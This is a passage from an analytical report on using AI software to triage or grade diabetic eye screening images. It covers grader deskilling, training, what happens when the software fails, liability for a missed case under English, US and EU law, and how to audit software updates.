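| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial can't rule out a real loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, not much less than the Polish fall. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

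The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is removed. If so, reduced attention is a better explanation than lost practice, since attention can recover quickly. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result reassuring, but over three years ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

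How far this evidence applies to eye screening depends on how the software is used. Colonoscopy software is advisory, marking the picture while the doctor looks at it. An eye grader who worked with advisory software and then lost it would be in a similar position to the Polish doctors. Under triage, the software selects which images a grader sees, but the grader can still read each one unaided. The grader can also look at a photograph for as long as needed, whereas a doctor moving a camera through the bowel can pass a growth without seeing it. The Polish result is therefore a reason to measure graders' performance from the start, but it doesn't show how much that performance would fall.

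### Scotland and the views of English staff

Scottish graders have worked on images that software has already graded since 2011, so they should be the best group for studying how this affects skills. But the Scottish comparison that the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers appraised was not designed to show whether graders' skills had changed since then. Its graders were better at recognising retinopathy than at passing images without it. This could be because they see a lot of disease and few healthy eyes, or equally because the test images were deliberately difficult.

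Scotland does show that a programme using software as a filter can still have three levels of human graders after 15 years.

Screening staff in England expect AI to bring both gains and losses. Willis, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, surveyed 262 people who worked in diabetic eye screening in late 2023. 65% agreed that AI could reduce the time spent on repetitive tasks, and 62% that it could help with staff shortages. Respondents also worried that it would reduce training opportunities and make the job less satisfying, and about two-thirds were concerned that managers would benchmark human performance against it. 71% thought AI could partly replace human grading, and 71% disagreed that it could do so entirely.

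People with at least ten years in their role were more negative about AI's effect on the workforce than those with less experience. The paper's figures show that clinical leads and managers were more positive than graders, although its text says the opposite. The survey described AI as a triage tool that would assist graders, and opinions might have been harsher if it had proposed removing the primary grader's job.

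In *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, an interview study, all the interviewees who would deliver the technology named over-reliance and deskilling as risks. No interviewee talked about learning new skills. Services can learn from such studies what their staff fear, which matters for recruitment, but the studies don't measure accuracy.

### Training new graders

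English trainees must complete at least 200 satisfactory supervised grades and get three satisfactory test scores before grading alone, according to PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening updates* (2018). In today's primary queue, 200 image sets would come from about 130 healthy patients, 24 with referable disease and two with R3. If EyeArt triaged the images first, 200 sets from the remaining queue would come from about 82 healthy patients, 44 with referable disease and four with R3.

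This is probably a good exchange for a trainee. Examples of R3 are scarce, and a service could build a training set of healthy images from the thousands that the software clears. Somebody would have to check those images first, or trainees might learn to treat the software's mistakes as normal.

Replacement creates a harder problem because it removes primary grading, the job in which graders gain experience. Secondary graders now correct many of a new primary grader's mistakes. Under replacement, new graders would start as secondary graders, and in one version of that design they could decide on their own to return a flagged patient to routine recall. The service would need someone to repeat all of a trainee's readings for much longer. English guidance already requires such repeat readings for graders who do not qualify on time.

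### Keeping graders competent

England's rules for maintaining graders' skills were written for a service in which people read every image set. The 2016 edition of Taylor and Widdowson's guidance required most graders to read at least 1,000 image sets a year. Optometrists who also graded could read 500 if they added ten online test sets. NHS England last updated the guidance in October 2024, so these numbers may have changed.

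AI could make the minimum of 1,000 readings a year difficult to meet. Eye News puts the English workforce at 1,250 graders. If all two million yearly visits had the same mix of patients as North East London, each grader would now average about 2,300 readings. The average would fall to about 1,400 if EyeArt were used as a filter, and to about 860 if it replaced the primary grader, which would be too few for every grader to meet the minimum.

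Part-time graders would be affected first. Rudnicka and colleagues report that the North East London graders work between 2 and 24 hours a week. If a service spread the reduction evenly, graders who now read fewer than about 1,600 sets would fall below the minimum under the filter, as would those who now read fewer than about 2,600 under replacement.

The minimum also counts image sets regardless of what they show, so a grader could meet it entirely with images the software had flagged and rarely see an ordinary healthy eye.

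Regular testing partly makes up for this. Under NHS England rules updated in October 2024, graders should complete at least ten monthly 20-image test sets a year, and take the current set before returning from a long absence. NHS England's quality-assurance staff review the results every quarter. *Recovery test sets* (2016) adds that services should stop a grader from working unsupervised after a red flag for low sensitivity. But the tests do not measure live work, as NHS England warns, and a grader who concentrates during a test may still rush through the daily queue.

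The 10% quality-assurance sample comes from live work. The *Diabetic eye screening audit schedule* requires a review of this sample and recommends doing it quarterly to find primary graders who miss disease. These reviews can continue under the filter, but secondary graders would need their own audit under replacement.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI, and separate audits of performance with and without it. An eye screening service could do this without additional readings if, instead of sampling a tenth of cleared patients, it chose a tenth of all patients at random and sent their images to graders whatever the software found. Graders would have read the flagged images anyway, and the cleared ones would serve as the quality-assurance sample. With 100,000 visits and 40 graders, each grader would get about 250 unfiltered image sets a year, 65% of them healthy.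 A 20% sample would double that and check the software more thoroughly, but would require about 5,000 more readings.

### When the software fails

Software can become unavailable for a few hours or permanently. *Artificial intelligence for DR screening* points out that most products run on remote servers, so they stop working if the internet connection fails. A manufacturer could also go out of business, or a service might have to withdraw a product after a faulty update.

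A short AI failure only causes a delay, because photographs can wait. Graders could begin with patients who had retinopathy at their last visit, since they are the most likely to need an urgent referral. A long failure is more serious if the service has cut its staff in proportion to the fall in human readings. With 100,000 visits, a service using the filter could do about 62% of the readings that a fully human pathway needs, and would fall behind by about 1,000 a week. A service using full replacement could do 38% and would fall behind by about 1,700 a week.

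New graders would take a long time to train. Taylor and Widdowson's guidance requires them to pass two online examinations before they work unsupervised, and to finish the full qualification within two years of appointment. Former graders could return sooner. *Return to Grading Following a Period of Absence* (2013) calls for them to complete online tests, have at least one session with the clinical lead or a deputy, and show that they have passed those two examinations. A service could therefore pay some former graders to keep taking their monthly tests as a reserve. It could also approve a second software product in advance, which would protect against the failure of one supplier but not a general loss of confidence in the software.

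Under existing guidance, services should have enough graders to cover sickness and leave. If they adopt triage, their staffing plans should also cover periods when the software is unavailable, and the cost of that cover should be subtracted from the savings. A service that kept all 40 graders for emergencies would be well protected but would save little on wages.

### How the risks differ between designs

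| Design | Practice that graders keep | How new graders learn | If the software fails for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | As much disease in total, about a third as many healthy eyes for primary graders | In the primary grader's job, with extra healthy images | Remaining staff can do about 62% of the work |
| Replacement of the primary grader | Secondary grading only | By starting in a more senior job | Remaining staff can do about 38% of the work |
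| Autonomous grading | None, unless the service keeps auditors | From audit images, if there are any | Nobody can read the images |
| Second reader or safety check | Every image set | As now | Most or all of the graders are still there |
| Adviser | Every image set, with the software's answer in view | With prompts that they may come to rely on | All graders are still there, but may have become less attentive |

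The triage figures assume that screening programmes use EyeArt and cut staff to match the fall in readings. Having graders record a provisional grade before they see an adviser's answer might reduce anchoring and also limit the loss of attention.

Autonomous grading carries the greatest risk in a country like England. A programme without graders cannot check its software or take over from it. Keeping enough graders to check the software would be affordable. If they read a random tenth of two million visits a year, the 200,000 readings would keep about 200 people at the minimum of 1,000 each. That is roughly one in six of the present workforce, enough to audit the software but too few to take over its work.

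A programme that never had human graders has no grading skill or capacity to lose. It could send a sample of its images abroad for grading, much as the researchers in Tanzania used English graders, but only as long as some countries keep training graders.

### Measuring the effect on graders

England already collects much of the data needed to detect whether graders lose skill as they get less practice. Graders take monthly tests, so researchers could compare the scores of those whose services have introduced the software with the scores of those whose services have not yet done so. If each grader's yearly score for healthy eyes typically varies by about five percentage points from chance alone, a comparison with 100 graders in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point fall. It would need more graders if whole services switched together, as they probably would. The comparison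 should begin at least a year before the switch, to establish a baseline, and continue for several years, because the colonoscopy studies with the clearest designs covered only months of exposure to AI.

Tests can't detect reduced attention, because graders know they are being tested. To measure it, researchers could add image sets with expert-confirmed grades to the daily queue without telling graders, some among filtered images and some among unfiltered ones. If graders kept their test scores but missed more disease among the filtered images than among the unfiltered ones, the problem would be attention rather than skill.

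To assess the effect on training, a service could compare accuracy in the first year of working alone between graders who qualified before the change and those who qualified after it. It could test its capacity directly by switching the software off for a week and counting the image sets still unread at the end.

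## Who answers for an error

Suppose a man with R3 retinopathy gets a letter saying he has none. New vessels are growing on the optic disc of his left eye, but he still sees well. This is his second clear result in a row, so his next appointment is two years away. After 14 months, one of the vessels bleeds and his sight clouds over. Hospital staff look up his screening photographs and find the new vessels in them.

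### The same mistake under each design

| Design | Who cleared him | Had a person seen his photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| Human grading today | A primary grader | Yes |
| Filter or replacement of the primary grader | Software | Almost certainly not |
| Autonomous grading | Software | No |
| Second reader or safety check | A human grader and the software | Yes |
| Adviser | A human grader who saw the software's all-clear | Yes |

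For this man, triage and autonomous grading are the same. The UK National Screening Committee's review stresses that the software would only sort patients into low and high risk before human grading, but most patients it sorts as low risk would get no human grading.

Triage does leave an organisation responsible for the result. NHS England's guidance makes each service's clinical lead, a senior eye or diabetes doctor, professionally accountable for the whole screening pathway up to referral, whether a person or a program reads the images. A clinic that uses autonomous grading has a doctor who ordered the test but may have nobody who can read a retinal photograph.

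But the clinical lead's role is to supervise human graders, monitor their accuracy and make sure they get further training. A lead can't retrain software and may not have chosen its threshold. Holding the lead accountable for the software therefore achieves little unless the lead can see how it performs and can stop using it.

### How England handles the case

NHS England commissions screening from local providers, which may be NHS trusts or companies. For example, it has announced on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, that it intends to award the service in Shropshire and Staffordshire to InHealth Intelligence, a private company, from January 2027. Grading software would add another party, the manufacturer, whose contract might be with the provider or with the NHS nationally.

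Under *Managing safety incidents in NHS screening programmes*, each provider is accountable for its own part of the pathway. A provider that suspects an incident must tell the regional quality-assurance service and the public health team that works with the commissioner. The provider then has three working days to establish the facts, and the other two bodies have two more to agree on how serious the problem is. In a serious incident, a team works out which other patients are at risk and whether to recall them. NHS England is revising this guidance because a new patient safety framework replaced the old one in April 2024, but services must still report screening incidents through the same channels.

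The guidance requires immediate notice of an IT malfunction, but software can wrongly clear a patient without malfunctioning. EyeArt, for example, cleared 12 of the 1,978 R3 visits in North East London while working normally. A wrongly set threshold would be a malfunction and could affect thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

Services can normally deal with an isolated minor error themselves if it is unlikely to happen again there or elsewhere. A software miss would be hard to classify that way, since other services may be running the same version. The national programme manages incidents in software it commissions, so who investigates would depend on who bought the product. If each provider bought its own, several services could investigate the same fault separately.

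But first, somebody has to connect the man's bleed with his earlier result. In its audit schedule, NHS England suggests looking for patients who needed treatment for symptoms within a year of a non-referable result. This man would fall outside that limit by two months. The limit made sense when everyone came back after 12 months, but it needs to be at least 24 months now that some patients wait that long. NHS England also suggests checking everyone with diabetes who turns up at hospital with eye disease, which would include him. It recommends doing both checks every year, but neither is mandatory.

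### Whether anyone has to tell him

English healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour to tell patients when something has gone wrong and to apologise. Screening complicates this because every test misses some disease. *Duty of candour*, the official guidance for screening programmes, treats missed disease as a recognised harm of screening, so a missed case does not automatically trigger the duty.

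The service must first review the case. The reviewers ask whether staff followed the correct process and whether the programme was meeting national standards. They then ask whether most staff would have made the same mistake. If most would not have, and the mistake led to moderate or serious harm, the service must treat the case as a notifiable safety incident. The legal duty then applies, and the service must offer an apology as part of it.

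This test would work well if a primary grader had overlooked obvious new vessels, but it works badly for software. The service may have used an approved product at the approved threshold, in which case the process was correct and the programme met its standards. No member of staff interpreted the image, so reviewers have nobody to compare with "most staff". Reviewers who read the guidance literally could conclude that nothing had gone wrong, even if any trained grader would have seen the vessels.

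NHS England could close this gap by holding software to the standard it uses for graders. Several graders would read the man's old photographs, mixed with other patients' so that they didn't know which eye had bled. If most of them found disease, the service would treat the all-clear as a substandard reading. Many software misses might count as substandard, since primary graders in North East London noticed some retinopathy in 98.4% of R3 patients. Misses on images that people also find difficult would not.

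The conversation with the patient would be much the same under every English design. Ideally, the clinician treating the patient explains what the review found, even if a different organisation did the screening. The patient can decline to hear it and change his mind later. Under triage, the clinician should also tell him that no person had looked at his photographs.

### Who pays in England

To win compensation for negligence, the man would have to show that his care fell below a reasonable standard and that he lost sight as a result. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal found for three women whose cervical smears a screening service had wrongly reported as negative. A competent screener should have avoided the mistakes. NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against the NHS in England, pays such claims for NHS trusts. Private providers of NHS care can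 join the same scheme or buy their own insurance.

If software cleared him, he would probably have to argue that the provider was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring it. A provider that followed national advice would have a good defence. He might therefore be compensated if a grader missed his new vessels but not if software missed them, even if the software misses fewer patients overall.

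A claim against the manufacturer might not help. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it may not cover software that a hospital uses over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing this area of law. Macdonald and colleagues treat liability as outside the scope of research on test accuracy, but say it needs careful consideration before any service uses the software on patients.

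A fairer arrangement would be for the provider to accept responsibility for the software's all-clears as if a grader had made them, and then recover any compensation it pays from the manufacturer where the contract allows. Britain does something similar for self-driving cars, where the insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim from whoever was at fault.

The cost of compensation might be noticeable. EyeArt would clear about six patients with R3 in every 100,000 visits. If one of them lost sight and received £200,000 (an invented figure), compensation would cost £2 per visit, compared with an estimated saving from triage of £4–5. However, the NHS already pays for some human mistakes, and the North East London figures suggest that human graders send home more than twice as many patients with R3 as EyeArt would. The extra cost would come mainly from compensating patients who could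 not prove negligence.

### Manufacturers' liability in the United States

When the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, the autonomous product, it allowed clinics to act on the result without a doctor interpreting the photographs. It also created a category for retinal diagnostic software, with conditions that similar products have to meet. These include clinical testing, user training and a written protocol for identifying software changes that could affect safety.

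The original authorisation covered adults aged 22 and over with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specified the camera. A clinic that used the product on other patients would take on more of the responsibility. Even when a clinic keeps within these limits, FDA authorisation does not settle who is liable for a mistake.

In 2019, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis. Under the policy, developers must accept this liability, for instance through insurance and their contracts with users. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, takes the same position on its product and carries malpractice insurance.

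The argument for holding the manufacturer liable is that a family doctor with a retinal camera cannot check the software's answer. Making the doctor pay for misreadings would discourage clinics from using the product without making it more accurate. The manufacturer can improve the software and spread the cost of mistakes over all its customers.

Both organisations have an interest in the policy, since it protects the AMA's members and makes Digital Diagnostics' product easier to sell. But a promise to the clinic does not necessarily give the patient a direct claim, and it is worth little if the company fails without enough insurance. It also would not cover a clinic that took poor photographs, ignored a patient's complaint of floating spots in his vision or failed to arrange follow-up.

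The AMA's policy concerns autonomous systems, but its reasoning also applies to triage. If the software clears a patient and no grader sees the images, no grader can correct its reading. A manufacturer that describes its product as support for human graders should still have to answer for the patients the product clears without them.

### Devices, oversight and defective products in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before they go on sale. Approval covers a stated purpose, so a hospital that buys software approved for advising graders cannot assume it is also approved for sending patients home without a human checking their images.

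The EU's AI Act will add more duties. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs this kind of outside assessment. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance on its results, overrule it and stop it.

Article 14 requires human oversight proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve every result. Triage could therefore comply if trained staff monitored the software and had the power to switch it off. Autonomous grading could too, but a clinic without graders would need outside help to recognise when the software was wrong.

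These duties don't yet bind manufacturers. The Act as passed in 2024 applied them to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The new Product Liability Directive comes sooner. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It makes clear that software is a product, so a patient won't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between the two, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link if the patient shows that it is likely.

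Even so, this man might not win. No product detects every case, so one wrong all-clear does not by itself prove a defect. A court would have to decide how much safety a patient is entitled to expect from the product. The manufacturer might point to the product's published sensitivity, while the patient might argue that no safe product clears an eye with obvious new vessels. The directive gives patients in England no such claim, because the UK has left the EU.

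### Whether the letter is an automated decision

Data law gives people special protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The UK's rules changed on 5 February 2026, when the relevant parts of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took effect. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. But Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* points out that strict limits remain for sensitive data, including health information.

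The rules apply if the system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposes a broad definition of "decision" that includes a conclusion or outcome. A result such as "No retinopathy, come back in two years" seems to count as a decision under that definition.

Under triage, the second and third conditions need separate answers. No human is involved in the result for a cleared patient outside the quality-assurance sample. Managers chose the product and its threshold, and graders check a tenth of the other cleared patients, but none of them considered this man's case. For flagged patients, a grader decides, so the rules should not apply as long as that grader really reads the images.

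It is less certain whether the letter is "significant". A decision qualifies if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. The result determines when patients are next screened and whether they are offered hospital care, and European regulators, in guidelines on the earlier rules, gave decisions affecting access to health services as an example of a significant effect. A service could argue that most cleared patients are healthy and get the same letter a grader would have sent. But since it can't know which of its all-clears are wrong, it would be safer to treat them all as significant.

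If that is right, an English programme using triage would need a specific legal basis. The new Article 22B allows such decisions to use health data if the patient gives explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision must be required or authorised by law, or necessary for a contract, and the processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The NHS usually relies on a different ground, the provision of healthcare, which would not be enough by itself. If the programme relied on consent, it would have to keep human grading for patients who refused.

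Scotland already has to consider this, because its software has cleared patients since 2011. Ministers could settle much of it by regulation. *Rights of the data subject*, the part of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that contains these rules, lets them specify what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from March 2026, explains how organisations can work out whether the rules apply to them. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, the earlier guidance will stay available until the new version is final.

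Patients would have the right to be told about the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. With EyeArt, about 46,000 patients in every 100,000 visits would get an all-clear that no person had checked. If 2% of them asked for a human reading, graders would have about 930 more image sets to read, which is manageable. The right would give patients some control but do little to find missed disease. The man with R3, for example, would probably not have asked for a human reading, because he could see well and his letter said that he was healthy.

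EU law produces a similar result with stricter rules. Article 22 of the EU GDPR, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions. If the decisions use health data, a service needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

EU law can also apply to screening systems that keep a human grader. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A hospital whose graders almost always accepted the software's advice might face the same argument.

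### Reviewers who take the blame

A service could try to avoid these rules by having someone approve every all-clear. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, cites European guidelines that require human involvement to be meaningful, not just "a token gesture". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply this idea inconsistently.

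A token reviewer can also be worse than none. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A grader who had to approve hundreds of all-clears an hour would catch few mistakes. But if the man with R3 lost his sight, the grader's approval of his result would be on record, and investigators might focus on the grader rather than the software or the workload.

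The adviser design carries the same risk. The GPs in Navarre accepted nearly all of the software's proposals not to refer, though each decision was formally theirs. A GP who wrongly overruled the software would also look worse afterwards than one who wrongly agreed with it, which gives reviewers a reason to follow its advice.

Human reviewers do sometimes use their power to overrule the software. The Navarre GPs overruled many of its proposals to refer, but most of the overruled cases that an ophthalmologist reread did need referral. So a reviewer needs the skill to find the software's mistakes as well as the authority to correct them.

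A service can measure this by seeding the reviewer's queue with images that the software wrongly cleared and counting how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer also needs enough time to read each image properly. If a reviewer has to approve every all-clear and each approval takes as long as a normal reading, triage saves no time on those patients. If each approval takes a few seconds, the service shouldn't hold the reviewer responsible for the result. It would be more honest to tell patients that the all-clear is automated and make the organisation answer for it.

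### When the software changes

An update can change which patients the software clears, so the UK National Screening Committee's review recommends that the programme consider monitoring beyond what manufacturers must do, including assessing the changes in each update.

Since June 2025, rules in Great Britain have required manufacturers to collect information on how their devices perform after they go on sale and to report serious incidents to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. But a manufacturer can't report a wrong all-clear that no hospital has traced back to screening. It may also pool its results from many countries, which could hide a problem that affects only one English service or its older patients.

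Evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. The committee's favourable finding on EyeArt in 2021 concerned v2.1, but the product had reached v3.0.0 by the time of the North East London study. If a manufacturer could change its software without telling the service, a programme might end up using a version it hadn't approved.

Before accepting a software update, the NHS could run the old and new versions on the same stored images. Processing the 1,978 R3 image sets from North East London would take less than six hours at ten seconds each. Experts could then review every patient whose result had changed. This would detect a loss of sensitivity to R3 much sooner than checking the 10% sample of cleared patients, which would rarely include a missed R3 case. The NHS would have to withhold the images from manufacturers, who might otherwise train their software on them, and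 add new ones as cameras changed.

After the update, the service could track the share of patients flagged each week. With 100,000 visits a year and EyeArt flagging 48.5% of them, chance would typically move the weekly share by about one percentage point. A change of more than three or four points would suggest a fault, a camera problem or a different mix of patients. The weekly share would not reveal a problem confined to R3, which makes up only about 1% of visits, so the service would need both checks.

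A better version also raises the question of what to do about old mistakes. If it were run on the past year's images and flagged 3% of the patients the previous version had cleared, people would have to reread about 1,500 image sets for every 100,000 visits. Most would probably be false alarms, but some might show R3 in patients who were not due back for another year. The man in the example might have been one of them. The service should decide before each update whether to recheck old images, because once it knows that the software may have missed disease in a patient, it has to investigate.

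In the United States, the FDA can approve some changes in advance by authorising a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out what the manufacturer may alter and how it will test the result. The manufacturer then does not need a new application for each planned change, but a clinic still needs to know which version it is using.

### The contract and audit that each design needs

Under every design, the contract should require a record of each patient's images, the software version, the threshold, the result and who looked at the images. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the software missed the man's new vessels, a setting was wrong or a grader overruled a correct flag. The contract should also set a minimum level of insurance so that the manufacturer can pay what it has promised.

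| Design | What the contract should settle | What the service should audit |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The provider answers for software all-clears as it does for a grader's, and can recover costs from the manufacturer | A sample of cleared patients, and hospital cases within 24 months of an all-clear |
| Replacement of the primary grader | The same, and whether one secondary grader may overrule a flag | The same, and a sample of overruled flags |
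| Autonomous grading | The manufacturer answers for misreadings, and the clinic for photographs and follow-up | A random sample that outside graders read, and whether flagged patients reach a specialist |
| Second reader or safety check | The provider answers for the final grade, and the manufacturer for failing to meet its stated accuracy | Disagreements, and disease that appears after both readers found none |
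| Adviser | The provider protects graders who reasonably follow the software's advice | How often each grader follows the advice, and how many planted errors they catch |

The contract matters most in autonomous grading, because the clinic is least able to check the software itself. An English programme using triage would still have graders who could recognise a problem, but they would need routine access to some of the images the software clears.

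The quality-assurance service would also have to change what it measures. Under NHS England's operating model, which is being revised, the service checks accuracy through the graders' monthly tests. It could give the software the same tests, but they would contain too few cases of R3 to reveal a small decline in accuracy. The large bank of stored images would be more useful.

The contract should also let the clinical lead stop using the software immediately, without paying a penalty. If the service owed the manufacturer for a minimum number of readings, a lead who suspected a fault would have a financial reason to wait for proof.
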